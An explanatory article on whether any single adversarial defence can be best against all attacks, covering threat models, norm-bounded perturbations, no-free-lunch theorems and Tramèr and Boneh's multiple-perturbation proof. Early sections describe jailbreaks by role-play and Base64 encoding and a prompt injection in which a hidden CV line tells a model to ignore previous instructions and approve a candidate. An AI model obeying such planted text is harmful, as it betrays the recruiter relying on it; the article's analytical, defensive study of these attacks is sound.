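# The no-free-lunch argument applied to adversarial defences: why no single defence is best against every attack

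## Attacks, defences and what it would mean for one defence to be best

The no-free-lunch argument, applied to adversarial defences, is the claim that no single way of protecting a machine-learning system works best against every attack. An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail. A defence is anything that makes such inputs less likely to succeed, or less harmful when they do. The phrase "no free lunch" comes from theorems of the 1990s about optimisation and learning, and security researchers have since used it for several quite different results. Whether the claim is true depends on which attacks count, what "best" means, and which of those results the speaker has in mind.

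### Attacks on classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a classifier misread it, though a driver would still read the sign correctly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes demonstrations against simple spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

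The later and most common form of their method changes the image in small steps. The attacker computes how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the error. If the total alteration exceeds the permitted size, the attacker reduces it to that size. The attacker repeats these steps, often hundreds of times, until the model gives a wrong answer or the attacker gives up.

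A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and can run the procedure above directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can still be effective. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack it, and try the same altered inputs on the real target.

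The part of the threat model that matters most for comparing defences is the perturbation set: all the altered versions of an input that the attacker is allowed to use. For images, researchers usually define it by choosing a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and setting a limit. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring whether they are up or down. Two alterations of a four-pixel image show how far these measures can disagree:

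| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

An ℓ2 limit of 5 allows both changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 3 allows only the change spread over all four pixels, and an ℓ1 limit of 8 allows only the change concentrated on two. So a guarantee for everything within the ℓ∞ limit does not cover the concentrated change, even though the two changes are equally large in ordinary (ℓ2) distance.

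*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Researchers pick limits this small so that no allowed change alters the correct label.

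Defences are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack the threat model allows. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Running an attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the model on more inputs. A mathematical certificate gives a lower bound, often a very conservative one. Most published figures are upper bounds, so a defence can look strong just because its testers attacked it poorly.

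### Attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Others encode the request, for example in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits. Vassilev and colleagues say the encoding trick works because the model's general training included enough encoded text for it to learn to decode the request, but its safety training didn't include such text.

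Prompt injection works through material that the model reads on somebody's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, with no enforced boundary between them, and may follow the hidden line. The attacker is a third party rather than the user, as in a jailbreak, and the user is often the victim. Some writers also count jailbreaks as prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues call the hidden-text kind "indirect".

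Neither attack has a natural counterpart to the pixel limit. An attacker can completely rewrite a request, translate it, or spread it over a long conversation, and no norm meaningfully measures how far the result is from the original. Researchers therefore tend to test language models against a list of known techniques and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. A lower rate is better for the defender, unlike robust accuracy, where higher is better.

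### The main families of defence

Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Developers repeatedly generate new examples against the current model during training, which takes a lot of computation. The resulting model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered inputs.

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size alters the output. Randomised smoothing, for example, has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This gives a provable guarantee against ℓ2 changes. Formal verification analyses the network's arithmetic directly, but it requires so much computation that it has mostly been limited to smaller networks.

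Input preprocessing adds a component that rewrites each input before it reaches the model, for instance by removing noise from an image or paraphrasing a prompt. This is a wrapper defence if the model itself is unchanged. Detection and filtering use a separate check, often a second model, to block inputs or outputs that look hostile. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

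The usual first defence for language models is trained refusal, in which developers train the model, after its general training, to decline harmful requests. Other defences limit what a system may do, on the assumption that some attacks will get through anyway. David C relays a simple rule of this kind, that a model reading material from some party has only that party's privileges. A model reading e-mail from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools.

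Comparing defences across these families takes care, because they do not all reduce the same quantity. Suppose a planted instruction tells an e-mail assistant to forward private messages, but the assistant has no permission to send anything. The limit on permissions stops the attack completely if "success" means that the messages were forwarded, but has no effect if it means that the model tried to obey. Two testers who define success differently could therefore rank the same two defences in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

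### Three meanings of "best"

Suppose that the testers have settled on one measure. Two defences and two attacks are enough to show why the choice of a winner can remain open. The figures below are invented, and give the share of inputs that each defence still gets right:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Defence B | 30% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

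One defence dominates another if it does at least as well against every attack considered and better against at least one. Neither defence dominates here, because A does better against attack 1 and B does better against attack 2. Dominance is the most demanding sense of "best", and the most useful when it holds, because a defender can choose the dominant defence without knowing which attack is coming.

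Calculating average performance also requires knowing how often each attack occurs. The table's average gives both attacks equal weight, and the two defences tie at 50%. If attack 1 instead makes up a fraction p of all attacks, A keeps 20 + 60p per cent and B keeps 70 − 40p per cent, so A wins whenever attack 1 accounts for more than half of attacks. Such averages suit damage that no attacker chooses. Croce and colleagues, for example, average over types and severities of damage when they test classifiers on blurred or noisy photographs. The weights are unreliable when people choose the attacks, because attackers who learn that a system runs defence A have reason to switch to attack 2, and p then falls towards zero.

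Worst-case (or minimax) performance is how well a defence does against the attack that hurts it most. B wins by this standard, with 30% against A's 20%. The standard fits an attacker who knows the defence and can pick either attack, and much research on robust classifiers uses it. Croce and colleagues mention that DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, was criticised partly for reporting average performance over several attacks instead of the worst.

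Even the worst-case column can overstate how well both defences do if the attacker can try both attacks on each input and keep whichever works. At most 20% of inputs survive both attacks under A, and at most 30% under B. Either figure could be as low as zero, depending on how many of the same inputs the two attacks break, so B's lead could vanish or reverse. RobustBench's standard test combines its four attacks this way, running each one only on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

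All three verdicts hold only for the attacks and defences in the table. If we remove attack 2, perhaps because the attacker cannot carry it out, A is the better defence. If we add a defence C that keeps 80% against attack 1 and 70% against attack 2, C dominates both A and B. Nothing in the table rules out such a defence, so we can conclude only that neither of the two existing defences dominates the other, which is a much weaker finding than that no defence could dominate.

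### Four claims under one name

Researchers have used the name "no free lunch" for several different claims about adversarial attacks and defences. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, used it for a theorem about the loss a learner suffers when an attacker may be present. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, used it for a proof that, for certain kinds of data, modest changes fool any imperfect classifier. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, used it for the finding that ℓ∞ defences protect poorly against ℓ2 attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used it for the informal remark that for any attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

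Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who appears with probability q and has an attack that adds at least α₀ to the loss of even the best model of a given kind. They proved that every model of that kind then has an expected loss of at least L + qα₀, where L is the lowest loss attainable without an attacker. The theorem assumes that such an effective attack exists. A second theorem shows that a richer kind of model can do better, given enough training data, unless the attacker has an effective attack on that kind too.

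Behind these and looser uses of the phrase lie four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. **All defences are equal on average over all attacks.** Only a proof can establish this, since nobody can test every attack. Applying it to a real system also takes a reason to think that the proof's way of weighting attacks resembles what the system will face.
2. **No defence dominates.** Head-to-head tests can show this for the defences and attacks that somebody has tested. Extending it to defences that nobody has built takes a proof that certain kinds of protection conflict.
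3. **Every defence fails somewhere.** One successful attack settles the matter for one defence. For a whole class of defences the claim again needs a proof, with conditions that a reader can check against the case in hand.
4. **Robustness costs something else.** The cost may be accuracy on ordinary inputs, computing time or over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. The evidence has to include measurements of those things, as in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of the side effects of jailbreak defences.

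The claims are related, but less closely than their shared name suggests. If all defences were equal on average, none could dominate, because a dominant defence would have a higher average whenever every attack carries some weight. But averages can differ without any defence dominating. If defence B kept 60% against attack 2 instead of 70%, neither defence would dominate, yet A would average 50% and B 45%. A dominant defence can also fail on some inputs. The imaginary defence C beats both rivals but still gets 20% of inputs wrong under one attack and 30% under the other. Robustness might also make C take ten times as long to run, but that would not be evidence that some other defence resists attacks better.

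The claims are easy to confuse in ordinary language. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which tests combinations of defences for language models, starts from the premise that no single defence is "universally effective". Literally, this means that every defence fails against some attack. A reader choosing between products could easily take it to mean that none is better than the rest, which is a different claim and may well be false of the products on offer.

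## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and whether they apply to defences

The claim that all defences are equal on average over all attacks has the same form as a theorem about search. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies programs that look for the best item in a finite list of options by trying one at a time. A delivery-planning program, for example, might compute the length of one route after another to find the shortest. The paper proves that any two such programs do equally well on average over all possible problems. The theorem doesn't involve an attacker, so anyone who wants to apply it to defences has to say what corresponds to the problems and justify averaging over all of them.

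### The theorem about search

A problem here is a function f that gives every option a cost. With N options and M possible costs, there are M^N possible problems. A search algorithm picks its next option on the basis of the options it has already tried and what they cost, and it never tries the same option twice. After m steps it has seen a sequence of m costs, which we can call d. Theorem 1 is that, for any two algorithms a and b, any m and any d,

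Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains exactly the sequence of costs d in its first m steps on problem f, and Σ_f adds this probability up over all problems. An algorithm that makes no random choices either obtains d on a given problem or doesn't, so each side of the equation counts the problems on which it does. Because the counts match for every sequence, the two algorithms also have the same average over all problems on any score that depends only on the costs obtained. The theorem does not cover computing time, which depends on more than those costs.

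The smallest interesting case has two options, each with a cost of 0 or 1, which makes four possible problems. There are only two search algorithms, one that tries option 1 first and one that tries option 2 first. The last two columns show how many steps each algorithm takes to reach the lowest cost in each problem.

| Costs of options 1 and 2 | Seen, option 1 first | Seen, option 2 first | Steps, option 1 first | Steps, option 2 first |
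|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both algorithms produce each of the four possible sequences exactly once, so no score based on those sequences can separate them. The same holds in larger cases, because over the full set of problems, the costs already observed carry no information about the rest. For example, if option 1 costs 0, option 2 costs 0 in half of the remaining problems and 1 in the other half. An algorithm that uses earlier costs to choose its next option therefore gains no advantage over the full set.

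Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested all 24 orders of searching four options on 16 problems. The results on the full set of problems agreed with the theorem. Sroka then made new sets of problems by adding and subtracting the original 16 functions, and some orders consistently outperformed others on those sets.

### When the equality fails

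Deleting one problem from the table is enough to break the tie. Without the problem with costs 1, 0, trying option 1 first takes one step on every remaining problem, while trying option 2 first takes 4/3 steps on average. The remaining set still contains the problem with costs 0, 1 but not its mirror image.

A set of problems is closed under permutation if shuffling the costs among the options of any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that the equality holds for a set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. With two options and two costs, 7 of the 15 non-empty sets are closed. With eight options and two costs, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of roughly 10^77. In *Recent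 Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, they worked out the exact condition for problems with unequal probabilities. Roughly, shuffling a problem's costs must leave its probability unchanged.

The counts alone are weak evidence about practice, since nobody chooses a set of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint's other argument is better. In most real problems, some options are neighbours and have similar objective values. For example, two delivery routes that differ by one swapped stop are usually about equally long. Shuffling the values can put the highest next to the lowest. So a set of problems cannot be closed under permutation if it requires neighbours to differ by less than the largest difference between any two options in any of its problems.

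Some critics instead dispute the assumption of finite lists. Yang (2012), in *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch*, notes that the theorem usually fails when options vary continuously, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reaches the same conclusion for functions of real numbers, apart from a few extreme cases. This objection hardly applies to defences, because digital images and prompts of limited length both fit the original theorem's assumption. An image has finitely many pixels and brightness levels, and a prompt of limited length has finitely many characters.

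### The parallel theorem about learning

Wolpert had proved a similar result for supervised learning, in which a program studies labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and the learner has to predict which are tasty. Suppose it has been given the labels for six of them. There are four ways to label the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%. A learner that always predicted the opposite of the pattern so far would do just as well.

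Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the labellings that fit a set of observations. With n inputs, k labels and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the data. Exactly k^(n−m−1) of these give an unseen input any particular label, so any prediction for that input is right in 1/k of them. In their example, the inputs and the labels are both the numbers from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, even though most people would guess that 0 goes to 0.

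The restriction to unseen inputs is essential because a learner that memorises its examples beats one that forgets them if the test includes those examples.

### An average over every possible attack

The learning theorem averages over true labellings that the world might have. People who compare finished defences usually have a test set with known labels, and are unsure about the attacks. Suppose, then, that an attack is any rule T that replaces each input x with some input T(x), and that all such rules are equally likely. Suppose also that K labels are equally common among the original inputs. A classifier succeeds on x if it gives T(x) the label that x had. Let q₁, …, q_K be the shares of all possible inputs to which the classifier gives each label. Its average accuracy follows in three lines:

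1. For any x, the altered input T(x) is equally likely to be any input, so the classifier gives it label k with probability q_k.
2. The original label is k for 1/K of the inputs, so the average accuracy is q₁/K + … + q_K/K.
3. The classifier gives every input exactly one label, so the shares add up to 1, and the average is 1/K.

This result does not depend on how good the classifier is. With two photographs of cats and two of dogs, there are 4⁴ = 256 attacks. Averaged over all of them, a perfect classifier scores 50%, and so do a classifier that swaps the two labels and one that labels everything "cat". Adding a wrapper defence doesn't change this average, because the wrapper and the model together still give each input one label. Detectors differ slightly because a tester has to decide whether rejecting an input counts as a success.

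A version of the first claim, that all defences are equal on average, is true and easy to prove, but it relies on a very strange set of attacks. In the worst case, if a classifier uses at least two labels, an attack can replace every input with one that the classifier labels differently from the original's correct label, which reduces accuracy to zero. A classifier that labels everything "cat" keeps its accuracy of 1/K under any attack, so the best worst-case defence under this threat model is a classifier that ignores its input.

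### Attacks that keep the true label

Most of the 256 attacks change what the picture shows. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the derivation counts the answer "dog" as an error, even though it is correct. An adversarial example here would be an altered photograph that still shows a cat.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a change "relevant" if it alters an input's true class and "irrelevant" if it does not. Liu also distinguishes between scoring a classifier's answer against the original input's class and scoring it against the altered input's class. The 1/K result depends on the first measure. Under the second, a perfect classifier scores 100% against all 256 attacks, because "dog" is correct whenever the altered input is a photograph of a dog. Testers generally use the first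 measure, since they know the original's class and often have no independent label for the altered version. This is reasonable as long as the attacks don't change the true class, because the two measures then agree.

Now suppose that T(x) must have the same true label as x. Let c be the correct labelling, the function that gives every input its true label. Then c(T(x)) = c(x) for every permitted attack, so a classifier that computes c is always right. In the example with four photographs, 16 of the 256 attacks preserve all the labels. Averaged over these 16, the perfect classifier scores 100%, one that mislabels a single cat scores 75%, and one that labels everything "cat" scores 50%. The correct labelling also dominates every other classifier. If another classifier mislabels some input, an attack that maps originals of the same class to that input makes it misclassify them, while the correct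 labelling still classifies them correctly.

If attacks keep the true label, the claim that all defences are equal on average is therefore false. Nor can any general theorem rule out a best classifier for these attacks, because a classifier that labels every input correctly is one. This holds only if everything the attacker can produce has a single correct label. A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may not have one. If a tester allows any change below a certain size, and the attacker can turn both a 1 and a 7 into that halfway digit, no classifier can be right about both. Language models face a similar difficulty with requests whose harmfulness depends on who is asking, because a chemistry teacher and a poisoner could type the same words.

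Even where the correct labelling exists, nobody can write it down. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible photographs has about 7,400 digits. Developers know the labels of only a tiny fraction and have to train a model of limited size to supply the rest. In some families of models, robustness to one kind of change also conflicts with robustness to another, and these conflicts need their own proofs.

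### Methods for building defences and finished defences

The learning theorem is relevant to that search for the correct labelling. Adversarial training produces classifiers, so the theorem applies to it. It does no better on inputs outside its training data than a method that trains on deliberately wrong labels, when performance is averaged over every way of labelling those inputs.

But the theorem averages over the wrong set of labellings. Adversarial training relies on a slightly altered cat still being a cat. In almost all the labellings the theorem counts, neighbouring images have unrelated labels, so a slightly altered cat is as likely to be labelled a lorry as a cat. An attacker could hardly make a small change that kept the true label. Anyone who talks about small adversarial changes has therefore already excluded nearly all the labellings that make the methods equal on average.

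Sterkenburg and Grünwald derive a weaker claim that does not require the equal weighting. Every learning algorithm that uses only data performs badly in some situation where another such algorithm performs well. This is convincing, and it also applies to methods for building defences: no training procedure that uses only data will produce a good defence in every conceivable world. But we cannot infer from it whether two finished classifiers are equally good in the actual world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, similarly distinguish learning problems on which a method does badly from adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails.

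The weaker claim is also compatible with large differences between methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by Belot about programs that predict the next item in a sequence. For each such program, another does well in all the same situations and in some others too. The second program is better than the first by any reasonable standard, and a third is better than the second. Because this continues without end, no program is best, even though the programs are far from equal.

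### Free lunches against an opponent

The averages so far don't measure the worst case. Wolpert and Macready noted in 1997 that algorithms with equal averages can still differ in this respect. Suppose algorithm a beats algorithm b by 3 points on one problem and loses to it by 1 point on each of three others. Their averages are equal, but a's largest win is 3 points and its largest loss is 1.

In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready proved that the equality does not hold in self-play. A program in self-play practises a game by playing both sides, testing some combinations of move and reply. It then picks a move for its champion, the strategy it will enter in the game. The champion's performance is its worst payoff over all the opponent's possible replies. Some ways of testing and picking perform better than others when averaged over every possible table of payoffs.

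Their smallest example has two moves, two replies to each, and payoffs of 1/2 or 1, which makes 16 possible tables. Suppose the program has tested both moves against reply 2, and move 1 earned 1/2 while move 2 earned 1. The worst payoff for move 1 must be 1/2. The worst payoff for move 2 is 1/2 or 1, depending on the untested reply, and averages 3/4 over the four tables that fit the results. A program that picks move 2 therefore does better on average than one that picks move 1. The 1997 theorem rules out such a difference when the score depends only on costs the algorithm has seen, but here the score also depends on untested replies, and a single bad result limits the worst-case payoff.

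The same ceiling can save a lot of testing. Imagine a defender who cares about the worst case over three attacks:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 70% | 50% | 85% | exactly 50% |
| Defence B | 30% | not tested | not tested | 30% or lower |

Whatever the results against attacks 2 and 3, B's worst case cannot rise above 30%, so the defender can drop B and use the remaining tests on another candidate. Wolpert and Macready use this reasoning to show that a search that skips options like B is more efficient than one that keeps testing them, whatever the payoffs are.

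They also compared two ways of using a fixed number of tests, in a model where payoffs are unrelated and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number of options, the number of replies to each option and the number of tests are all equal. A program that tests one option against every reply can keep that option if its worst payoff is good and otherwise switch to an untested one. As the numbers grow, its average worst-case payoff approaches 1.37 times that of a program that picks blindly. A program that instead tests every option against one reply, and picks the best performer, does barely better than picking blindly. In this model, one good result against one attack gives almost no evidence of how a defence would do against the worst of a hundred. Real attacks are related, so a single result should be stronger evidence in practice.

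The model matches defence testing fairly closely. A defence is a move, an attack is a reply, robust accuracy is the payoff, and the deployed defence is the champion. The available replies can differ from one move to another, just as some attacks make sense only against particular defences. The opponent need not be all-knowing. In the example with 16 tables, Wolpert and Macready gave the opponent knowledge of only a quarter, a half or three quarters of the payoffs. The expected payoffs rose as the opponent knew less, but move 2 stayed ahead of move 1 by 1/4 each time.

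The match is loosest at the word "exactly" in the table. Wolpert and Macready point out that nobody can guarantee a move's worst payoff without trying every reply to it. A tester can try all three attacks on a list, but not every change below a certain size or every way of wording a request. When some attacks go untried, both worst-case figures are only upper bounds. An untried attack might bring A down to 10%, and dropping B could then have been a mistake. Eliminating B is sound if a certificate proves that A keeps at least 50% against the whole perturbation set and an attack within that set brings B down to 30%. Certified defences are therefore useful for ruling out other defences as well as for the protection they provide.

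Measured accuracies also depend on which inputs the tester used, whereas payoffs in the model are exact. If A scored 50% and B scored 48% on a few hundred images, dropping B would be rash. The 2005 theorem is about procedures for testing and choosing. It gives a defender reason to test in one order rather than another, but it does not identify a best defence or prove that one exists. It also doesn't extend to every contest, because Wolpert and Macready found that the no-free-lunch equality returns in typical biological coevolution, where species keep adapting to each other and nobody picks a champion to face a final opponent. Contests in which attacker and defender both keep adapting therefore need separate treatment.

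### The dispute over what the theorems mean

The importance of the original theorems depends on whether an average over all problems is meaningful. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it has little significance, because weighting every labelling equally assumes that examples carry no information about new cases. The theorems then show only that all learners are equal when learning is impossible. They add that Wolpert never justified this weighting, and they reject the demand that users of learning algorithms argue against it.

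Goldblum and colleagues support a similar objection with data. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nearly all randomly chosen labellings are incompressible, which means that no program much shorter than the full list of labels can produce them. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and several other datasets well below the length of a plain list, which all but rules out that the labels were random. They also took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, laid out the columns as pixels, and found that networks designed for images still learned to make good predictions. They conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building models in the real world.

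Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, defends a broader reading. Wolpert treats the equal weighting of problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim that all problems are equally likely. Wolpert argues that an uneven distribution of problems need not favour the algorithm someone has chosen, and that all algorithms perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. Wolpert accepts that an algorithm biased towards short programs will do well if real problems share that bias, but regards this as one more assumption about the distribution.

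Wolpert's best example compares cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learning methods on held-back data and using the one that does best, with anti-cross-validation, which uses the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. Nobody would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert points out that nobody has formally stated what we assume about the world when we choose cross-validation instead.

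Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that moving up a level does not help, because an equal weighting of distributions needs justifying just as much as an equal weighting of problems. They also doubt that cross-validation needs a general assumption about the world. Many standard algorithms take in both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user considers plausible. Learning theory can show that such an algorithm does well relative to that model. On this view, the user has to defend the model for each case, and the algorithm's justification is separate.

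Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Wolpert that experience cannot be the ultimate source of our assumptions about which kinds of problem the world contains. Learning from a series of past problems is itself a learning problem, so the same count applies to it, and after any number of past problems, every possible next problem fits the record equally often. They do not conclude that all learners are equally good, and argue instead for favouring predictions that a short program could make from the information already available.

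Some recent work accepts the theorems and focuses on problems with structure. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) treats the search for a best optimisation algorithm over all problems as meaningless, and recommends comparing algorithms within restricted classes of problems. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) describes problems whose structure a network can discover as "inexpensive lunches", because the discovery still requires data. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) supports the theorems by proving a version for unevenly distributed inputs. Critics had objected that a common version assumes evenly distributed inputs, which are rare in real data.

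For defences, much of this dispute disappears once someone specifies a threat model. Wolpert and Macready argued in 1997 that structure justifies an algorithm only if people know the structure and use it to choose the algorithm. The assumption that changes below a given size keep the true label is known structure, and adversarial training uses it directly. So even on Wolpert's reading, the theorems give no reason to expect an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one to do equally well against small changes.

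Wolpert's argument has more force against predictions that go beyond the threat model. Suppose defence A has survived more published attacks than defence B, and a buyer expects A to survive more of next year's attacks too. Wolpert describes two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have done better on most past problems, but there are as many possible universes in which that lead reverses as in which it continues. To expect A to stay ahead because of its record, the buyer has to assume that new attacks will resemble old ones.

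In ordinary machine learning, that kind of assumption is usually safe and very useful. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a developer could use 20,000 held-back examples to pick the best of 100 million models, and that the chosen model's accuracy on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on the held-back ones. This holds only if the new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones, and an attacker who has studied defence A has a strong incentive to use examples from a different source.

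## Attacks that no single classifier can resist together

Two kinds of attack can each leave enough information to recover the correct label, yet one can turn an example into the same input that the other produces from an example with a different label. A classifier that faces both must get some of those inputs wrong. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that this happens for some simple data in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They call two kinds of attack mutually exclusive perturbations if no classifier's average error against the two is lower than that of guessing. With two equally common labels, this means an average error of at least 1/2.

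### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example in the proof is a list of numbers, not an image, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise. The other d numbers are weak features, each drawn from N(yη, 1), the normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d, and α is a positive constant. Tsipras and colleagues had introduced this distribution to study the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

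Take d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, so that η = 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 for positive examples and −200 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

The attacker may make either an ℓ∞ change of size 2η or an ℓ1 change of size 2. The ℓ∞ attack can shift every feature by 0.04 at once, which hardly affects x₀ but can move the sum of the weak features by 400, taking a typical positive example from 200 to −200. The ℓ1 attack can make changes that total 2, which is enough to turn x₀ from 1 into −1 but moves the sum by at most 2.

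| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Average of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the weak features' sum | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Always answers +1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Theorem 1 is that no classifier has an average error below 1/2 against these two attacks. By this measure, a classifier that ignores its input is therefore as good as any other.

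### Why the errors add up to one

The proof pairs attacked examples that no classifier can tell apart.

1. Start with a positive example. The ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature. The weak features now look like those of a negative example, while x₀ still looks like that of a positive one.
2. Start with a negative example. The ℓ1 attacker reverses the sign of x₀. Now x₀ looks like that of a positive example, while the weak features still look like those of a negative one.
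3. The two altered examples have exactly the same distribution. If a classifier answers +1 on it with probability a, its error is 1 − a on the example that was positive and a on the one that was negative. The two errors add up to 1.
4. The same holds for a negative example under the ℓ∞ attack and a positive one under the ℓ1 attack. Averaging over the labels, the classifier's error under the ℓ∞ attack and its error under the ℓ1 attack add up to 1.
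5. The attacks in steps 1 and 2 are only particular choices within the limits. The most harmful choices do at least as much damage, so the average error is at least 1/2.

Because of step 5, the accuracies in the table can total less than 100%. An attacker who always reversed x₀ would correct it in the 5% of examples where it was originally wrong, leaving the x₀ classifier with 5% accuracy. A sensible attacker leaves x₀ unchanged in those examples, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to zero.

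The argument depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer, so more training data, more computing power or a wrapper defence would not help. A detector could avoid some mistakes by refusing to answer on suspicious inputs, but it could not classify more inputs correctly.

Tramèr and Boneh's theorem also rules out a dominant defence for these data and attacks. To match both the x₀ classifier and the weak-feature classifier, a defence would need at least 95% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack and at least 97.6% against the ℓ1 attack, but no classifier's accuracies against the two attacks can total more than 100%.

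The sizes of the attacks matter because each is large enough to reverse one of the two sources of information. If the ℓ1 limit is lowered from 2 to 0.9, the attacker can no longer push x₀ past zero, and the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time against both attacks. If the ℓ1 limit stays at 2 and the ℓ∞ limit is lowered from 0.04 to 0.01, the weak-feature classifier scores 84% against the ℓ∞ attack and 97.6% against the ℓ1 attack. The data are the same in all three cases, so whether ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness conflict depends on the attack limits as well as the data.

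### Rotations and shifts

An attacker can also rotate or shift a picture slightly, which changes many pixel values by a lot but leaves it easy to recognise. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image's width. The attack tried 31 angles with 25 shifts each and kept whichever combination fooled the model. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93% to 3%.

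Tramèr and Boneh analyse this attack by arranging the features on a grid and letting x₀ vary a little around y. The weak features all have the same distribution, so shuffling them changes nothing, and a rotation or shift matters only because it moves x₀. Tramèr and Boneh therefore model a rotation or shift as swapping x₀ with the feature at one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

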